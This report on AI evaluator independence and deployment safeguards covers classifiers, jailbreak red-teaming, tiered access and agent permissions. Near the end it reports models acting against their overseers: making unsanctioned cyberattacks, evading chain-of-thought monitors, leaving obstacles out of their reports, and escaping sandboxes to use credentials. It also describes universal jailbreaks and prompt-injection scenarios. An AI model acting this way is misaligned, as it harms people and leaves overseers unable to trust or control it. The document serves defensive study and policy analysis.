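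Accenture's size makes it less dependent on evaluation fees. It has about 799,000 people and had revenue of roughly $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in equal parts over five years, it would add only about 0.3% to that revenue each year. Losing that income would barely affect Accenture, whereas a small evaluator that lost its main client might have to close. Accenture had also announced a similar business partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). That makes it less dependent on Anthropic, but also gives it commercial ties to two of the developers it might evaluate.

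Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of OpenAI's models, is a different case because OpenAI reportedly wanted to own it. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, believing it could be more valuable otherwise. If the report is right, Goodfire's owners gave up a great deal of money to keep their company separate, which is some evidence of independence. But they could still accept a later offer from OpenAI or a rival, and a good relationship with OpenAI would make such an offer more likely.

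METR has the fewest financial ties of the three but depends heavily on invitations. Faculty's parent company could easily afford to lose Anthropic's fees, but it has a large business interest in Claude's success. Goodfire remains separate from OpenAI, though its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers.

### What payment does to auditors in other fields

The best-known warning comes from accounting. In the early 2000s, Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it. Koivula and Tlaie write that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Thousands of people then lost their jobs and pensions when Enron collapsed. Because Andersen earned consulting fees, its position was closer to Accenture's than to that of an evaluator paid only for its report.

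A single scandal cannot show how often payment affects an auditor's judgment. Credit ratings allow a comparison, because some agencies are paid by the companies they rate and others by investors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Strobl and Xia on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid in each way. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

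Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan then tested the effect directly by changing who chose and paid the auditors of factories in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and made inaccurate reports grounds for losing certification.

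But plants could shop around for a favourable report. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. So some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

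1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

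Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had reported readings just under the limit for most plants, perhaps because a much lower figure would have looked suspicious or required real evidence.

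| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors than back-checkers found a reading within the limit, for all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The auditors' honesty depended on which system they worked under. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both, and those firms reported more pollution at plants under the new system, so the reform had not simply replaced dishonest firms with honest ones.

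The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

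The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many remained over the limit. Duflo and colleagues think those plants responded because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the standard. These penalties could be severe, as the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the study.

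The researchers introduced the first three parts of the reform together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They have some evidence about the fourth, accuracy pay. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when this pay began, but they had not randomised its timing. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. For instance, without random assignment of auditors, a plant could still favour lenient ones, and without back-checks it could pay an auditor on the side.

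### What carries over to AI

The result weakens the common argument that certification, rotation and concern for reputation will keep evaluators honest even when developers choose and pay them. Gujarat had rules for certification and rotation, but false reporting was still widespread. However, Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and AI differs from pollution control in several important ways.

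There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent their results. Most are nonprofits whose staff chose the work because they worry about AI, and their reports contain many findings that are unwelcome to developers. Pressure is more likely to lead an evaluator to soften a sentence, accept a narrow scope or leave out a finding it cannot fully prove. The Gujarat study did not measure these distortions.

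Random assignment would be difficult for AI evaluations. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified to do the same job. By contrast, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes AI evaluators as a handful of small groups. These groups also have different expertise, so a biology specialist such as SecureBio could not take over METR's investigation of an agent's behaviour. An independent body could still choose among the qualified evaluators in each field, even if there were only two or three, so the developer could no longer pick the most lenient one.

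A fixed fee set in advance is easier to copy. The low price of audits in Gujarat also suggests a warning sign to look for in AI. If a developer offers an evaluator much less time or money than a proper assessment requires, it may be paying for a report without a proper assessment behind it.

Back-checks may be the most useful part to copy because they need few evaluators. A second organisation could rerun a random sample of tests or reread a sample of transcripts. But in Gujarat both teams measured the same pollutants with the same technology, while AI evaluators have few standard methods. Anka Reuel of Stanford University told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Two honest evaluators can easily disagree, as Britain's institute and OpenAI did about whether GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised targets.

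For the same reason, paying AI evaluators for accuracy could backfire. A pollution reading has a true value that a second team can measure. If AI evaluators earned more when their results matched a second evaluator's, they would have a reason to use the same method as everyone else, and might all miss the same danger.

The experiment also depended on a public authority. The state regulator helped run the study from the start and approved the changes the researchers tested, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The regulator could punish the worst polluters and require plants to accept an assigned auditor. A voluntary AI scheme could copy the central pool and the back-checks but would lack both powers.

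### Alternatives to payment by the developer

Under auditee-pays, the developer can refuse to renew a contract after a bad report. Other arrangements give that power to someone else:

| Who pays | Who can withhold the money | Who picks the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer | The evaluator may want to please its client |
| All developers, through a pooled levy | No single developer, if the levy is compulsory | The fund | Developers may jointly influence the fund |
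| Government | Politicians and officials | A public body | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
| Philanthropists | Donors | Donors decide whom to support, but developers decide whom to let in | Donations are unpredictable, and donors may have ties to developers |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer, or the developer from an approved list | An insurer cares mainly about losses that it would have to cover |

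Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each company would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, they estimated this at about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, similar to what a large American company pays for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The fund would also need a protected channel for reporting interference and penalties for companies that retaliate.

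A developer that rents its computing power instead of buying it might have little capital spending and so pay almost nothing. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, convene the first members and provide the first money. That might be the quickest way to start, but a company that dislikes its assessments can stop contributing to a voluntary fund.

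The proposed rate may also be too low. Anthropic's planned investment in evaluation averages $200 million a year, four times the most that Koivula and Tlaie expected from one company. (Some of Anthropic's money may go towards building capacity rather than doing evaluations.)

Anthropic now pays its own evaluator but prefers pooled or government funding in the long run, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. It says it will use different funding arrangements with different evaluators until such a system exists.

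Public funding removes developers' control over an evaluator's funding, but a government can underfund an evaluator too. The American institute's budget, for example, is only about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Governments may also be reluctant to publish bad news about companies they regard as important to the economy or national security.

Philanthropy has paid for much of the work so far, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors with no connection to the developers may also be hard to find, as the criticism of METR's ties shows. People who care enough about AI safety to fund it often know people at the developers or have invested in them.

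An insurer has a more direct reason to want accurate inspections, because it loses money if an inspector overlooks a danger. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Germany's TÜV organisations. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businesspeople founded an association that both inspected and insured steam boilers. But a boiler explosion does local damage, while an AI catastrophe could cost more than any insurer could pay. An insurer has no financial reason to care about damage beyond that point.

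A law can require audits without changing who pays for them. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits from 2028. Each developer would still hire its own auditor.

None of these payment models gives an evaluator the right to enter the developer's offices or see its records. A well-funded evaluator that needs the developer's invitation would still have the worry that Wijk and colleagues described.

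### The evaluators' open letter

On the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI. By October more than 200 researchers had signed. According to AFP and Reuters, the letter's conditions include the following:

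- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with those companies.
- It should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.
- It should control its findings.
- It should have broad access to the company.
- It should have protection from retaliation.

The third condition rules out a bonus for a favourable report but allows a flat fee, so Accenture's agreement could meet it. The second condition is much harder to reconcile with the joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also points out. Goodfire would have failed the first condition if it had accepted OpenAI's reported approach.

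METR's unpaid work appears to meet the first three conditions, yet its investigators still felt pressure over their wording. The condition on retaliation could address this, but only if retaliation includes quietly choosing a different evaluator next time. Such retaliation would be very hard to prove, since a developer can always say that another evaluator suited the task better.

Developers have accepted parts of the letter's position. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October 2026. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

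Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. This gives a new evaluator a reason to be agreeable at first, when it has the most to gain from the company's trust.

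OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports but would redact confidential information. It also said developers and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing starts and disclose conflicts of interest.

Some precautions that developers have considered to protect trade secrets could further reduce evaluators' independence. Developers could have their own employees observe the evaluators at work, or bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule would make an evaluator depend on one developer for access, and perhaps for income. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so developers can manage without such a rule for at least some evaluators.

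Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that without common standards, control over access gives developers leverage over what evaluators report. She said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### Could a fully independent evaluator know enough?

Strict rules on independence could exclude the most capable evaluators. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, as an opinion article in Fortune (2026) acknowledges. Miles Brundage, for example, led policy research and preparations for advanced AI at OpenAI before he launched AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing. A ban on former employees would exclude him and many others who know where a developer's problems are likely to be.

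Long relationships also help evaluators learn. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for instance, needed more than one visit to understand how OpenAI had assembled the data. If an evaluator had to leave after one assessment, its successor would have to learn such details from scratch.

The objection is convincing about past careers, but much less so about money and selection. A former engineer still knows how a training run works after she sells her shares in the company, and she can stay away from assessments of that company until she is able to sell. Likewise, an evaluator can learn just as much when someone other than the developer pays, as long as the payment covers the same amount of work.

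Dependence on future access is the hardest part to fix, because evaluators cannot learn much without the developer's cooperation. But evaluators can have access without the developer being free to withdraw it. Under Gujarat's new system, auditors could enter a plant that had not chosen them. An AI evaluator with a similar right could build knowledge over several years without worrying that one critical report would end its access.

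Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators who work with a single company to be replaced after a set period, so that they don't become too close to it. Replacing evaluators means losing their knowledge, but a developer could avoid losing it all at once by replacing one evaluator while another stays.

Until there are more qualified evaluators, developers will probably keep using some that have commercial ties to them. Those evaluators can still do useful work, especially on tasks that need a large staff. A smaller organisation with no business ties to the developer could then choose a random sample of that work and check it against the original records. This check would need far fewer people than a full evaluation, but the developer would have to give the smaller organisation the same access to the records that the evaluators had.

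## Safeguards that act while a model is in use

Even an independent evaluator examines a model only at certain times and sees only a sample of what it does. After release, people have far more conversations with the model than anyone could check by hand, and a few of those people want help with a crime. Deployment safeguards act on conversations as they happen or soon afterwards.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which changes the model itself. A deployment safeguard is separate from the model, so the company that runs the safeguard can change it without retraining the model. The safeguard can also still work after a jailbreak has got the model to cooperate.

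Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives an idea of how much a separate safeguard can add. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak attempts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's training alone stopped 14% of them, and adding filters around the model raised that to more than 95%.

Refusal training can also be less effective in a newer model than in an older one. In early tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than the older GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In response, OpenAI adjusted which requests the models refuse.

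### One request through the controls

Suppose a software company sells an assistant that maintains its customers' servers. The assistant runs on a model the company rents from an AI developer. An engineer at one of the customers types, "Check whether our web server has the flaw announced yesterday, and fix it if so." The request is legitimate, but someone who had stolen the engineer's password could type the same words.

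1. The software company checks that the engineer has logged in and may manage this server. The developer checks which version of the model the software company may use. Both can limit the number of requests, which slows down an attacker who needs thousands of attempts.
2. An input classifier, usually a smaller AI model, scores how likely the request is to be harmful. If the score is too high, the main model never receives the request.
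3. The main model reads the request, together with the software company's standing instructions, and either starts work or refuses.
4. An output classifier scores the answer while the model is writing it, and can stop it partway through.
5. To install the fix, the model has to use a tool. Ordinary software checks whether the assistant may change this server, and may ask the engineer to approve the change first.
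6. Later, staff or monitoring software look for patterns across many conversations, such as an account that has set off the classifiers forty times in a week.
7. If something harmful got through, the two companies close the account, undo the changes, warn anyone affected and update the classifiers so that the same trick stops working.

The developer and the business that deploys the model can each do things that the other cannot:

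| Control | What the developer can do | What the deploying business can do |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Decide which customers get which model | Check who its own users are and what each may do |
| Classifiers | Screen all traffic, including with classifiers that read the model's internal activity | Add filters for its own rules, usually working from text alone |
| The model's refusals | Train the model to refuse | Write standing instructions |
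| Tool permissions | Restrict the tools it supplies | Restrict access to its own files, accounts and servers |
| Later review | Compare traffic from many businesses | Compare conversations with what happened on its own systems |
| Incident response | Update classifiers or suspend a model | Cancel passwords, undo changes and warn customers |

The developer cannot tell whether the engineer should have access to the server, and the software company doesn't know if the same person has tried the same request through ten other businesses. An attacker may therefore get past both companies' safeguards even if each company does its part well.

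The right control also depends on the attacker. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list refusal training, rate limits, output filters and abuse monitoring as defences against someone who only types prompts. None of these does much to stop an employee who can change the settings or delete the logs. For insiders like this, they recommend dividing sensitive duties between people, requiring approval for changes and keeping audit records.

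Companies can review only the conversations they have kept, and customers may want them to keep less data. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun to address customer feedback, including feedback about data retention.

### Setting a classifier's threshold

A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the company acts on those that score above a threshold it chooses. If it lowers the threshold, it catches more harmful conversations but also turns away more honest users.

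Because harmful requests are rare, even a tiny error rate on honest ones produces a lot of false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- Harmful conversations flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Honest conversations flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flag in 106 is correct. If the company blocks everything the filter flags, it interrupts about 10,000 harmless conversations to stop 95 harmful ones. If staff instead spend five minutes reviewing each flag, they need about 840 hours.

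Now suppose a more careful classifier checks only the flagged conversations. It keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones:

- Harmful conversations still flagged: 95 × 0.90 ≈ 86
- Honest conversations still flagged: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

Almost half of the remaining flags are correct, and staff could review them all in under 16 hours. But about 14 harmful conversations now get through instead of five. The company could catch some of these by lowering the first filter's threshold. That would send more honest conversations to the second classifier, but most of those users would never notice. (All of these rates are invented.)

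The best threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. When the classifiers for Anthropic's Claude Fable flag a request, a less capable model answers it. For Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, that model is Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An honest user who sets off the classifiers by mistake still gets an answer, so Anthropic can set a lower threshold than if it refused flagged requests.

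Anthropic started cautiously. It said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic claims the new safeguards are just as robust, according to Help Net Security. The drop in blocks can't confirm this, because either a better classifier or a more lenient threshold would reduce blocks. An outside evaluator could check by trying the same harmful requests on both versions.

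OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6.2 with tighter default restrictions on riskier cybersecurity requests. According to Infobae, the company acknowledged that this blocks some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work.

A classifier's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work in practice. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared several kinds of detector for prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to treat the attacker's text as instructions. No detector was best in every setting, and results depended heavily on the threshold for flagging a prompt. A detector may generally score attacks higher than honest prompts but still miss many attacks when the threshold is strict enough for real use. The paper also cites research in which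 detectors flagged harmless prompts because they contained words such as "ignore" or "system". A company that reports how many attacks its filter caught therefore also needs to report how many harmless prompts it flagged.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters are the best documented of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which its developers designed to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most questions in a dangerous field. An untrained person trying to build a chemical weapon would need correct answers to many questions and could not check the answers, so a jailbreak that works only once or twice would be much less useful.

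The researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. It might permit high-school chemistry, for example, but forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals. An AI model then wrote example conversations for each category. The researchers translated and rephrased these, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They then trained one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

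After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as the score passes the threshold. This lets users read an answer while the model is still writing it.

Anthropic first invited people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none got full answers to all ten forbidden questions. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testers therefore need to attack the whole system, since the surrounding software can respond too late even when the classifier is right.

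The prototype refused too many legitimate requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a cheaper and less restrictive version. This version let through 4.4% of the 10,000 generated jailbreaks. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four succeeded, all in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses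 as they appeared.

### The 2026 successor

Further tests showed that attackers could sometimes make the question and the answer each look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to get past but cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair of classifiers.

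They reduced the computation needed in two steps. First, they screened every exchange with a small classifier and sent only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Then they replaced the small classifier with a probe, which is a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity. The model already produces this activity as it writes, so the probe adds very little computation. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

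In the final system, the probe scores every exchange. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, but the system flagged only 0.05% of traffic for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

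The paper compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
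| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filter adds roughly 1% to computing, down from 23.7%. This reduction is plausible, and it leaves a developer little reason to keep the filter off to save money.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older design in the table refused only 0.073%. Compared with that design, the drop is about a third. The two intermediate systems also refused less than the final one.

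The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also weaker than it looks, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were as vulnerable as the oldest one in the table, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the rewards partway through. Still, testers spent over 1,700 hours on attacks without finding a universal jailbreak, which is a good result.

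That result depends on who was attacking. Participants in Anthropic's reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table either, but experts working outside the programme found one using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, the month after the paper appeared, Britain's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

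Combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, probably because their errors overlapped less.

### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

AISI measures safeguards partly by how long its experts need to get past them. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology presented this increase, from minutes to several hours, as a sign of progress.

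The increase applies only to certain kinds of request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's red-teaming, describes one model that took the team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The talk attributes such improvements to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models being naturally harder to jailbreak. A developer that has protected its model well against one danger may therefore have done very little about another.

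Cybersecurity has received more attention since then. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's red team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

These times come from skilled attackers, but if one of them publishes a jailbreak that took six hours to find, others can copy it in minutes until the developer fixes it. The time a developer takes to notice and respond may therefore matter as much as the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak.

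An attacker can also choose the weakest model on the market. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) tested four models with the same 1,500 jailbreaks, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 assembled by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
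|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Timm and colleagues work with FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems. They treat these results as a minimum standard and warn that a model that passes may still be insecure. The test left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, including AISI's technique from February. But it shows that the strongest safeguards have a limited effect on total risk while other capable models lack them, because someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok for the price of a meal out.

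### One model, several versions

The same knowledge can help a hospital's security team and the people attacking the hospital, so any single threshold for blocking requests will either block some of the security team's work or let through some requests that help the attackers. Under tiered access, a developer sells the same model with different safeguards to different customers.

Anthropic applies different safeguards to Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. In September 2026 it offered Mythos 5.1 only through trusted access programmes, with safeguards designed to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The 5.2 versions, released in November, keep this arrangement. Fable 5.2's classifiers block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing programs that exploit software flaws, and most biology research tasks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable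 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply for Mythos through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences.

Businesses that subscribe to Claude Enterprise can get limited access to Mythos 5.2 without joining the cybersecurity programme. They can use it only inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. Anthropic controls what these customers do with the model instead of vetting them for unrestricted use.

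In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over safety concerns. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that the government lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added classifiers to block more cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 came back later, for a smaller group of users. A developer that expects its sales to depend on safeguards in this way has a commercial reason to build good filters before its competitors do.

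OpenAI keeps one name for each model but lets some customers do more with it than others. It added classifiers against cyberattacks to GPT-6 Astra and set stricter limits on GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers who want broader help with cybersecurity must go through additional vetting, TRT Haber reports. The stricter limits were justified, because in OpenAI's internal test on recently published browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

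Tiered access depends on effective vetting. A developer may approve a respectable organisation without knowing every employee who will use the model, and a thief with one employee's password gets the same access, so approved accounts still need monitoring. Strict vetting can also exclude legitimate users, such as an independent researcher who finds flaws in free software but may have no employer to vouch for her.

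### Models that anyone can download

The safeguards described so far depend on whoever runs the model choosing to use them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any classifiers, account checks or later review. They can also remove its refusals, because a little further training can undo much of the developer's safety training. The developer cannot close the user's account or take the model back.

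A business that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can still add every control described above, but an attacker will avoid the businesses that do. Some protection can also remain in the model itself, for example when developers remove dangerous material from the training data.

Open-weight models limit how long safeguards on closed models can keep an ability from attackers. The AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a filter on a closed model keeps attackers from using a new hacking ability, they may have to wait only about half a year for an open-weight model that has it.

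A half-year delay is still useful if defenders get the ability first and use it to find and fix flaws, which is one argument for giving them early access to models like Mythos. The closed models will also have improved by then, so their filters will be limiting misuse of newer abilities. The delay is less valuable in biology, because no equivalent of a software update can protect the population from a new pathogen.

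### Use inside the developer

Filters for customers do not automatically cover a developer's own staff. Employees may use a model for months before its public safeguards are ready, and some need an unfiltered version for testing. Public filters are also meant mostly to catch people misusing the model, whereas the danger inside the company is that the model itself may do something nobody asked for.

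One filter can sometimes guard against both misuse by users and attacks by the model itself. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI explains that it turned off the model's cyber classifiers for the tests because they are also meant to block unauthorised attacks by the model. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that attacked Hugging Face had no such protection.

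OpenAI has since added controls for internal use. GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach its "High" level for self-improvement, the ability to help develop better AI systems. Before letting more of its staff use the model in Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour and better isolated its research environments. It also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

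Control Room's value depends on what it can detect. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was sometimes better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Both new models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Thezvi thinks monitors could still catch particular sabotage attempts for now, if they watch the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

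Outsiders need the developer's invitation to test internal controls, so the public has much less evidence about these than about public filters.

### Permissions for agents

When a chatbot writes something harmful, a person still has to act on it, but an agent can act by itself. What an agent is allowed to do therefore matters more than what it writes. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can change a database.

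Suppose an agent answers customers' emails and can issue refunds. Each day, ten emails contain hidden instructions to send the writer $5,000. A classifier catches 95% of them, so on average one gets through every two days, and the business loses about $2,500 a day. If the business requires a person to approve any refund over $50, and the attackers settle for that amount, it loses about $25 a day. The classifier is no better than before, but a mistake now costs a hundredth as much. (The numbers are invented.)

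Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires. They also recommend human approval for risky actions, isolated environments, logs of everything the agent does, and tools that accept only requests in a fixed format. The business should not put passwords in the agent's written instructions, because a user may get the model to reveal them.

Better training reduces the need for such limits but does not remove it. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment), and most of the tasks were impossible without escaping from it. Claude Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, which is still more than 50 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than earlier models did, so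 it may behave differently in ordinary use. Keeping passwords out of an agent's reach prevents it from using them whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October 2026, after setting stricter limits, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

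Permissions are a limited safeguard because they restrict the kinds of action an agent can take, whatever its purpose. An agent that may send emails can send a fraudulent one, and an agent with no permissions is of little use. Human approval can also become a formality. A person who receives two hundred requests a day will soon stop reading them, so businesses should require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending money.

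## Safety tools built outside the developers

Few businesses have the staff to build their own monitors for AI agents, and few outside evaluators can write all their own tests. Most rely on software that another organisation maintains. It matters which organisation that is, because whoever controls a safety tool decides what it checks for.

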